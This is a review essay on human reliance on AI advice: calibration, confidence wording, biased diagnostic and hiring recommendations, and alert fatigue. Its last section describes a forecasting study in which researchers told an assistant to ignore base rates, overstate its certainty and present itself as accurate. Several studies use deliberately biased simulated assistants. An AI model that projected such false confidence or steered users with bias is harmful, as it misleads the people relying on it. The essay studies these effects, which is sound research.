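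The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues called its advice calibrated on eight puzzles, where it was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They called it miscalibrated on seven, where it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The other five had the middle confidence label. Human accuracy rose by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

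The AI was right slightly less often on the calibrated puzzles, so higher accuracy there cannot explain a difference that large. Fregosi and colleagues do not report how the correct advice was split between the two sets, but only one split fits their odds ratios: four correct out of eight in the calibrated set and four out of seven in the miscalibrated set.

The same odds ratios also give approximate switching rates, which show where the difference came from.

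| Advice | Label | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High confidence | Corrected about 62% of their wrong first answers |
| Correct | Low confidence | Corrected about 18% of their wrong first answers |
| Wrong | High confidence | Gave up about 33% of their right first answers |
| Wrong | Low confidence | Gave up about 13% of their right first answers |

Misplaced high confidence made people more than twice as likely to abandon a right answer. But most of the 18-point difference in gains came from good advice that people ignored because it was labelled low-confidence. The puzzles were hard (people in a pilot solved only about 26% of them alone), so participants had few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to correct. Among experts who are usually right on their own, misplaced high confidence would probably do more harm than misplaced low confidence.

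Fregosi and colleagues measured how much people depend on a label when it happens to mislead them, so their 2-point figure doesn't show how people would fare with a miscalibrated assistant in general. Every participant worked with the same AI and saw both sets of puzzles. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant will sometimes be wrong with high confidence, and the study's definition would count each of those answers as miscalibrated.

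Participants relied heavily on the confidence labels, although the labels were almost useless for judging whether the AI was right. Over the session, the AI was right on four of the seven puzzles with a high label, two of the five with a middle label and four of the eight with a low one. Participants also rated advice with a high label as more useful than advice with a low one (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). The difference between calibrated and miscalibrated advice was much smaller (2.21 against 2.09).

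Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that showing everyone the same puzzles in the same order is a weakness. None of the first three puzzles had wrong or misleadingly labelled advice, because the researchers didn't want people to lose trust in the AI early on. The miscalibrated puzzles therefore came later on average, when participants may have been more tired. They were also different puzzles from the calibrated ones, and a correct answer may have been easier to recognise on some than on others. Randomly assigning labels to puzzles would rule out both explanations. The difference is large enough that it would probably remain, but its exact size is uncertain.

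### The reviewer's own confidence

When a reviewer disagrees with an assistant, they have to weigh its displayed confidence against their own, which can also be miscalibrated. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance relied on an AI less than others did. This fits Caplin and colleagues' finding that overconfident people did worse mainly because they overrode correct advice.

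In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the reviewer's own confidence. Their participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was calibrated on the 20 profiles that participants judged. On ten, its confidence averaged 60% and it got six right. On the other ten, its confidence averaged 90% and it got nine right. By Fregosi and colleagues' item-by-item standard, seven of these 20 predictions would count as miscalibrated, because six were right with low confidence and one was wrong with high confidence.

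In a first study with 94 people, those whose confidence in their own answers was worse calibrated showed more under-reliance on the AI (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). Ability may explain part of this, because Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as either under-reliance or over-reliance, and people who are bad at the task give more wrong answers whatever they think of the AI. Showing the AI's confidence to some participants reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and made no significant difference to accuracy.

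A second study, with 241 people and no AI, compared three ways of improving the calibration of people's confidence in their own predictions. One group had to write down why their prediction might be wrong. Another could bet coins on each prediction. The third made 20 practice predictions, learned after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, and then saw a chart of their overall pattern. All three groups became more accurate than a group without help, but only the writing and practice groups became better calibrated. Writing down reasons was more demanding. The group without help had the worst calibration but rated its confidence as more appropriate than the writing and practice groups did.

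Ma and colleagues chose the practice with feedback for their final study, in which 117 people worked with the AI and saw its confidence. When trained participants disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. They rejected correct advice less often than untrained participants did, but they did not accept incorrect advice significantly less often. Only the trained participants' final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%.

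The AI may have contributed little to this apparent complementarity. Trained participants were right on 78% of profiles before they saw the AI's advice, and their accuracy did not rise significantly afterwards. Practising on 20 profiles with the answers had probably made them better at predicting incomes.

Trained participants made fewer errors than untrained ones when the AI's confidence pointed the right way, but more when it was misleading, because they sided with whichever of the two was more confident. An overconfident assistant could make this drawback much larger. Suppose a reviewer reports 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time, and the assistant displays 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time. Before training, the reviewer's answer is chosen when they disagree, which is the better choice because the reviewer is more accurate. After training, the reviewer reports 75% confidence,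 so the less accurate assistant's answer is chosen instead. Ma and colleagues therefore advise designers to check that the AI is calibrated before trying to calibrate its users.

### What readers infer from wording

Percentages and labels make the assistant's confidence explicit, although different people interpret them differently. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels partly because 75% had counted as high confidence in one earlier study and as medium in another. Chatbots built on large language models usually give neither percentages nor labels, so readers have to judge from the wording of an answer how far to believe it.

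*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge whether a language model's answer is right. It later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine (2025). In its main experiments, 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

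Steyvers and colleagues measured a language model's confidence using the probabilities it computes as it produces text. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Readers never saw these probabilities. The table uses AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to compare how well the model's confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

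| Model and questions | The model's internal confidence | Readers of its ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had usable information about which of their answers were doubtful, but readers received very little of it. Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap. Readers' estimates of the answers' accuracy were much further from the truth than the models' own, mostly because readers overestimated. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers on it.

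The calibration gap may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%. A reader who expected a chatbot to perform as it does on ordinary questions would understandably have overestimated its accuracy here. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, though, because overrating every answer equally doesn't change how the answers rank.

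In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their responses with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their internal confidence. They also varied the length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest version gave only the phrase and the answer, in about nine words.

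Readers gave the lowest probabilities after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". Long explanations also made them more confident than short ones, and short ones more confident than none, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase, which is not a meaningful difference. So a model can make readers more confident by writing more, even if its wording is cautious.

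*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes a similar effect in people checking factual claims. Without help, they were unsure of themselves. When they read retrieved passages or a model's explanation, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgement was wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, because developers adjust models towards the answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Another possibility is that once a model has given an answer, it produces the text that best fits that answer, usually text that supports it.

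### Matching the words to the confidence

If readers take phrases like "I am not sure" seriously, a developer could close much of the gap by having the model use them only when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with their existing data by keeping only the readers' estimates for explanations whose phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. For all three models, these estimates were better calibrated than those for ordinary explanations and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

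Because it was a simulation, no participant used a model whose phrasing was consistently informative. The phrases they saw had little to do with whether the answer was right. People who used a consistent model for weeks might learn to rely on its phrases more, or they might stop noticing them, as people do with routine warnings.

Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was, scoring 51% to GPT-3.5's 52% and 45% to PaLM 2's 47%. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants were no more accurate when the analysis was restricted to matching phrases.

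The reason is that most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants did not know enough physics or history to supply the right answer, even when they could tell that the model's answer was doubtful, and they had to answer on the spot. Li and colleagues' participants could recognise a fair number of cities themselves, so they had a reasonable alternative when the AI's answer was doubtful. Confidence information improves a reviewer's decisions only if the reviewer can do something useful with a doubtful case, such as answering it themselves, looking it up or passing it to someone who knows.

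### Overrating one's own results

After working with an AI, people may also have to judge how good the finished work is. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Participants had ChatGPT open beside the questions and had to consult it at least once per question. Afterwards, they estimated how many questions they had got right.

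In *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), people who took a test with AI estimated their score at about 17 on average, but scored about 13. They did about three points better than an earlier group who took the same test without AI, but worse than ChatGPT alone. Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to accuracy, since it was high whether they were right or wrong.

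Fernandes and colleagues then ran a second study with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI, and paid a bonus to those whose estimate matched their score. People still overestimated their scores. Among those without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves the most, a common pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Among those with AI, strong and weak performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts.

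*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers an explanation for this change. People normally judge their ability partly by the quality of what they produce, since a novice's essay tends to read like one. With AI, a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's, so they can no longer judge their ability this way.

A simpler explanation is that much of the participants' apparent overconfidence in themselves may have been overconfidence in the AI. In the chat logs, most participants pasted in the question and accepted the answer. For them, estimating their own score amounted to estimating ChatGPT's, and Steyvers and colleagues had already found that readers overrate a model's answers. Fernandes and colleagues also found that participants with more technical understanding of AI were more confident but less accurate in judging how well they had done, which fits either explanation.

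*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) also found that participants who chose to rely on an AI's advice did not check it thoroughly and missed key information. Their responses were more detailed than those of other participants, probably because the AI's output was long, so a supervisor who judged the work by its detail would have been misled as well.

### Newer models and harder questions

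Most of these results come from models that much more accurate ones have since replaced, and some of the numbers would not hold for current models. If an AI now solved 19 of the 20 LSAT problems and people copied its answers, an estimate of 17 would be too low rather than too high. But fewer errors would not make the remaining ones easier to spot, and reviewers who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

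In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each participant solved ten LSAT questions with predictions from a more recent model, ChatGPT-5. Some saw only the predicted answer, while others also saw an explanation by a language model, an explanation by an expert, or the predicted probability of every option. The analysis reports separately how often people agreed with correct predictions and how often they answered correctly despite incorrect ones.

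Newer models can also be miscalibrated in a way that does not show in an average. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* describes an April 2026 preprint, which found that the stated confidence of GPT-4o and o3 exceeded their accuracy most on difficult tasks and fell below it on easy ones. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard–easy effect.

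Suppose an assistant displays 85% confidence on easy questions, where it is right 95% of the time, and 65% on hard ones, where it is right 55% of the time. If half the questions are hard, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so it would count as well calibrated under Li and colleagues' definition. A reviewer who believed these figures would still trust it too little on the easy questions and too much on the hard ones. Most of its errors are on the hard questions, where the reviewer is also likely to have the most trouble finding them.

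## Recommendations whose errors run in one direction

Suppose two assistants each recommend accepting or rejecting 1,000 job applicants, and both are 90% accurate. One rejects 50 good applicants and accepts 50 poor ones. The other rejects 100 good applicants and makes no other mistakes. If reviewers correct 30% of each kind of error, 35 mistakes remain in each direction for the first assistant, so the total number accepted is still right. For the second, 70 wrongful rejections remain, so 70 too few applicants are accepted.

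Adding reviewers doesn't solve this, because the assistant pushes all of them the same way. The same is true of scores. If an assistant marks every essay 10 points too high, its average over 100 essays will be 10 points too high too. If its errors are instead random, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average is typically off by only about one point. But random errors cancel only over many cases, so five reviewers who see the same mistaken score for one essay all face the same error. Cancelling also protects only totals and averages, so it doesn't help the 35 good applicants whom the first assistant's errors shut out.

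One-sided error is also hard to detect from a few cases. A reviewer who handles 20 applications with the second assistant will see about two errors. Even if they recognise both as wrongful rejections, this could easily be chance, because two errors by an even-handed assistant would fall in the same direction half the time. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only after six errors in the same direction, which would happen about 3% of the time with six errors by an even-handed assistant. Seeing six errors takes about 60 applications if the reviewer spots every error, and about 200 if they spot 30%.

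### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested deliberately biased advice on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, these clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Each clinician saw two patients without AI predictions, three with predictions from a standard image-reading model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

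In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model's prediction depended on. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows how it changed with AI.

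| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a moderate benefit or none.

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than standard predictions raised it. If a hospital's model behaved like the biased model for more than about a fifth of patients and like the standard model for the rest, its predictions without heatmaps would lower clinicians' average accuracy. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about a third. These figures are rough because the estimates behind them are uncertain.

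Three biased predictions are too few to reveal a pattern. A heatmap could expose the fault in a single case, but only if the clinician realised that the highlighted bone was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Many were not looking for this kind of fault. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

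In the experiment, clinicians did worse with this biased model than alone. The result doesn't show how much of the harm came from the errors running in one direction, because Jabbour and colleagues did not test a model that was equally inaccurate but erred at random.

### The same amount of error, biased or random

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) compared accurate, biased and noisy advice using simple algorithms with preset answers. In one experiment, 120 people watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They first worked alone, then did 30 rounds with each algorithm. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average. The noisy one's errors were just as large on average but went in both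 directions.

In every round, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer, so any change in these estimates came from what they had picked up in earlier rounds.

| Participants' own estimates | Average lean to the right | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Before using any algorithm | 0.6 points | 15.0 points |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.3 points | 13.5 points |
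| With the noisy algorithm | 1.2 points | 14.4 points |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.7 points | 14.7 points |

Only the biased algorithm made participants' estimates lean significantly further to the right than before. It did not significantly change the average size of their errors, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the effect. The shift was about 2 points, which was small compared with the algorithm's 25-point bias. When another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, their estimates leaned to the right by 5 points on average, and the lean grew by about a point per block.

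Participants also thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found that the two had influenced them equally.

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot followed a small bias from people to an AI and back to people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier (a convolutional neural network) on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

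The classifier exaggerated the bias because its training answers were unreliable. Participants were right only 63% of the time, so the faces were often a poor guide to their answers, and the classifier could predict more accurately by favouring the more common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers with the same 53% share, its bias was only 3 points.

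A new group of 50 people then gave their answers, saw the classifier's, and could revise theirs. Before using the classifier, they answered "more sad" 50% of the time. By the last block, 61% of their first answers were "more sad". This drift did not appear in a parallel experiment where people saw other people's answers instead.

Participants' beliefs about the source explained part of the difference. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 17% when Glickman and Sharot told them that the AI's answers came from a person. When participants believed that human answers came from an AI, they changed their own in 32% of disagreements.

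The classifier amplified the bias from 3 points to 15. The people who used it started with no bias on average and acquired about 11 points, so they adopted most of the classifier's bias but did not add to it. Glickman and Sharot also tested a real image generator, Stable Diffusion, whose pictures of a "financial manager" showed White men 85% of the time. After seeing these pictures, participants more often chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Seeing abstract patterns had no such effect.

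### Errors that persist after the assistant has gone

People can also keep making an assistant's errors after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest the rule was reversed. A simulated AI labelled 50 of the 60 pictures correctly but mislabelled all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

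In the second of three experiments, 199 people took part online. Those with the AI misjudged 35% of the pictures that it labelled wrongly, compared with 6% for those without it. Neither group made many errors on the other pictures. Over all 60 pictures, people with the AI were therefore right about 94% of the time, which was better than the AI alone (83%) but worse than people without it (about 99%).

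Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off. The people who had used it still misjudged 18% of the pictures with 40% dark cells, compared with 5% for the other group. For pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, they chose the label that the AI had wrongly given to similar pictures 2.9 times out of five on average, compared with 2.2 in the other group.

In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was removed. Half of the 197 participants worked alone first and misjudged 7% of these pictures. Their error rate also rose to 37% when they later got the AI, so practising without it had not protected them.

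Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI. Responses to the pictures with equal numbers of cells favour the second explanation, because carelessness alone would not push people towards one answer. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent the effect, as 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed errors.

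The pictures without AI came straight after those with it, so this is evidence that the bias persists for minutes. These experiments did not test whether a radiologist would keep an AI's bias for months after a hospital withdrew the AI.

### Warnings about AI errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found the same persistence and tested whether a warning could prevent it. In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. In the other two, with 198 and 243 participants, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong.

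| Experiment | What people read | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No error information | 29% | 19% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |

In the third experiment, a comparison group, which never had the AI, misjudged 4% of these pictures in the first phase and 6% in the second.

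The clearest support for warnings comes from the second experiment, where people who had read one made significantly fewer errors. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant, so the evidence for the advice to emphasise errors rather than accuracy is weak.

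In the third experiment, warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced persistence, because after the AI was gone, unwarned people did significantly worse than the comparison group and warned people did not. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups would be.

In the first experiment, even people who had read nothing about errors estimated the AI's error rate fairly well, at 22% compared with the actual 17%. But they could not tell from the rate which recommendations to distrust.

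### Hiring recommendations

In the tissue task, anyone who looked carefully could see that the AI was wrong, but when an assistant chooses between equally good job candidates, each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied this situation at the University of Washington with 528 people living in the United States.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without AI, then with recommendations from simulated language models. The moderately biased versions favoured either White candidates or the other group, about as often as three real language models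 favoured White candidates in the researchers' tests. The severely biased versions recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Picking three of the four qualified candidates means taking two from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often White candidates were the majority of those picked. The table gives the results for high-paid jobs.

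| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people picked more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

People followed the moderately biased recommendations so closely that their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted severe bias a little, but still mostly followed it. The candidates' CVs were equally strong, which probably made the effect larger, since people had no strong reason to prefer one candidate over another. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have passed over a better-qualified candidate because the AI did.

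A low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Even people who called its recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-paid jobs when it recommended only the other group. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes about race and status changed choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias against those stereotypes changed them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when it is familiar enough to recognise. Their analysis was exploratory, but it fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) found that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

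Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing. The test used reaction times to measure how strongly people linked race with social status. Taking it first shifted some choices away from stereotypes by about 13 points. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the shift was not specific to biased recommendations, so the result is poor evidence that the test helps people resist a biased AI.

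### Alerts for rare conditions

An assistant that neglects base rates raises mostly false alarms when true cases are rare. People searching without help tend to miss them instead. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) found that mammogram readers missed cancers when 1% of cases were positive but detected the same cancers when half were. *The message matters* (2024) reports an estimate that initial screening misses 20–40% of breast cancers.

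In principle, the alerts could point out cancers that the reader might miss, and the reader could dismiss the false alarms. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested ways of combining a reader's own search with software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Participants who searched each image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks from the start, without raising more false alarms. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, few chose to.

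*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) found that people who learned about the software's drawbacks in advance relied less on its marks but kept the benefits. Together with Kunar's result, this is some of the better evidence that people can use imperfect alerts without simply following them.

A common problem in hospitals is that staff stop responding to alerts. *Behind the mask* describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 (12%) were correct, and it missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alerts, including some that could have signalled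 that a patient was getting worse, and sometimes to switch them off.

Ignoring alerts doesn't correct the assistant's bias. A nurse who dismissed every sepsis alert would be right 88% of the time but would miss all 843 correct warnings. There were about seven false alerts for every correct one, so checking each alert would be worthwhile if catching one case of sepsis justifies more than about seven unnecessary checks.

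People don't always adjust to an alert's reliability. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds whether or not they were mostly reliable. Some earlier driving simulator studies found that drivers responded better to more reliable warnings, while others found little difference.

Telling reviewers how rare the condition is, or what share of alerts are correct, might help, but there is little direct evidence on either. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), a study of students taking an introductory machine-learning course, describes a known remedy of using counts instead of percentages. For the screening assistant described earlier, the counts would be 18 correct flags and 98 false alarms. Counts make the calculation easier, but they may not change what a busy reviewer does with an alert. In Kovach and colleagues'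 experiment, people who saw the AI's success rates beside its advice revised their beliefs in much the same way as those who did not, although the outcome in that experiment was not rare.

An overall accuracy rate like the one in Vicente and Matute's warnings can mislead when a condition is rare, because an assistant can be right in 90% of cases even though most of the cases it flags don't have the condition.

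It is also unclear whether people correct an assistant that handles base rates badly or add their own neglect of base rates to its errors. Von Felten and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this. They studied assistants biased by class imbalance, meaning that some diagnoses are much more common than others in the training data. They measured participants' own neglect by comparing their decisions about a rare disease and a common one, so participants did not have to calculate probabilities. The two biases reinforced each other, which suggests that people add to such an assistant's errors rather than correct them. But this was a single experiment, and hospital staff who have dealt with hundreds of false alarms may well behave differently.

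## Forecasting with an overconfident assistant that ignores base rates

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), people made forecasts with help from a language model that the researchers had told to ignore base rates and be overconfident. Their errors were 28% smaller on average than those of people whose assistant was a weaker model that gave no forecasts. A carefully instructed assistant reduced errors by 24%. The overconfident assistant therefore seemed to help as much as the carefully instructed one, but much of that result came from one of the six questions.

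### The experiment

On 21 November 2023, 1,152 participants recruited online made forecasts of six numbers for the end of December, and could enter any number. The researchers excluded those who failed an attention check or didn't use their assistant, leaving 991. Each participant received $5 for taking part, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won $100.

Two groups consulted GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models. The researchers told one group's assistant to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its instructions were to start from how similar events had turned out, weigh the evidence on both sides and give a range. They told the other group's assistant to ignore base rates and track records, take an extreme view, admit no uncertainty and present itself as an accurate forecaster. Neither version had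 internet access, and the model's training data ended in April 2023. The control group used an older model, DaVinci-003, which the researchers told not to make forecasts. Everyone had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the assistant as much as they wanted.

The researchers also asked both versions of GPT-4-Turbo for their own forecasts. To average people's errors across questions with different units, they divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question.

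| Question | Careful assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | People's error, control group | With careful assistant | With biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
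| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | – | – | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Both groups with GPT-4-Turbo did significantly better than the control group, but they did not differ significantly from each other. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), a journal version, reports the same results.

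Schoenegger and colleagues call the second assistant "noisy", but all six of its forecasts were too high, so "biased" describes it better. Its users were more accurate than the careful assistant's users on the share index, the flights and the hash rate, the three questions where the biased assistant's forecasts were least wrong. The careful assistant's forecasts were still closer to the truth on all six questions, so the quality of its advice can't explain why its users did worse on those three.

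### The bitcoin question

The hash rate is the computing power of the Bitcoin network. In the units the question used, it was in the hundreds of millions at the time, while one bitcoin cost roughly $40,000. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that some people confused the hash rate with the price. The median answer in the biased assistant's group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, and people in that group were at most half as likely to enter a number that could have been a price.

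If the true answer is 500 million, a person who answers 40,000 is off by almost 500 million, while a person who copies a forecast that is 57% too high is off by only 285 million. An assistant that tends to give large numbers could therefore help on this question even if it knew little about Bitcoin.

Without the bitcoin question, the average error is 0.40 with the careful assistant, 0.47 with the biased one and 0.67 in the control group. The difference between the two assistants is now significant (p = 0.024), and both are still better than the control. The researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, and they say the result needs further testing. Their reason is sensible, since mistaking a price for a hash rate has little to do with forecasting. But with so few questions, dropping a different one could also have changed which assistant had the lower error.

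Dropping the bitcoin question also affects a comparison between easy and hard questions. The control-group participants who rated the questions found the bitcoin and migrant questions hardest. With all six questions included, neither assistant's benefit differed significantly between hard and easier questions. Without the bitcoin question, the biased assistant's benefit was significantly smaller on harder questions, which the paper describes as a reduction in accuracy.

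By then, however, the migrant question was the only hard one left. Compared with the control group, people with the biased assistant had errors about 0.23 lower on the four easier questions but only 0.03 lower on the migrant question. The assistant's own forecast was also furthest from the truth on the migrant question, so the question's difficulty may not be why the benefit nearly disappeared.

The researchers expected the assistants to help weak forecasters most, but more and less skilled forecasters gained about equally. The researchers measured skill with only three short questions, so they could easily have missed a difference.

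They also changed their rule for extreme answers. Their published plan was to cap extreme errors only in the control group, but they capped them in all three groups after seeing that a few wild answers could make the groups' average errors differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Without a cap, the averages would mostly have reflected a handful of people. But the cap also makes it harder to see how badly an assistant can mislead someone, because an answer wrong by a factor of a million may count no more than one that just reaches the cap. Fewer answers reached the cap in the biased assistant's group, which accounts for most of that group's advantage.

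### Better individuals and a worse crowd

Organisations that collect forecasts often use the median because different people's errors partly cancel, but errors that come from a shared assistant don't. Across all six questions, the median forecast's error was 0.41 with the biased assistant, 0.52 with the careful one and 0.55 in the control group. Without the bitcoin question, the errors were 0.28, 0.11 and 0.15, respectively. On those five questions, the biased assistant reduced the average person's error from 0.67 to 0.47 but nearly doubled the error of the median.

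Both can happen because a few very bad answers can greatly raise the average error while hardly affecting the median. In an invented example, five people forecast a number that turns out to be 100, first alone and then with an assistant that suggests 150.

| | Forecasts | Average individual error | Median forecast | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20, 90, 105, 130, 400 | 85 | 105 | 5 |
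| With the assistant | 120, 130, 140, 150, 150 | 38 | 140 | 40 |

The assistant greatly improves the forecasts of the people who said 20 and 400. It moves the other three people's forecasts away from the truth, and those three forecasts determine the median.

If an organisation uses the mean forecast instead, a simple identity shows how much accuracy it gets from the spread of opinion:

squared error of the mean forecast = average squared error of individuals − variance of the forecasts.

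For the five people alone, this gives 19,485 − 17,084 = 2,401. With the assistant, it gives 1,580 − 136 = 1,444. The assistant reduces the individuals' squared error by 92% but reduces the mean forecast's squared error by only 40%, because it also removes nearly all of their disagreement. In this example, the bad assistant improves the crowd's mean forecast, although it makes the median forecast worse.

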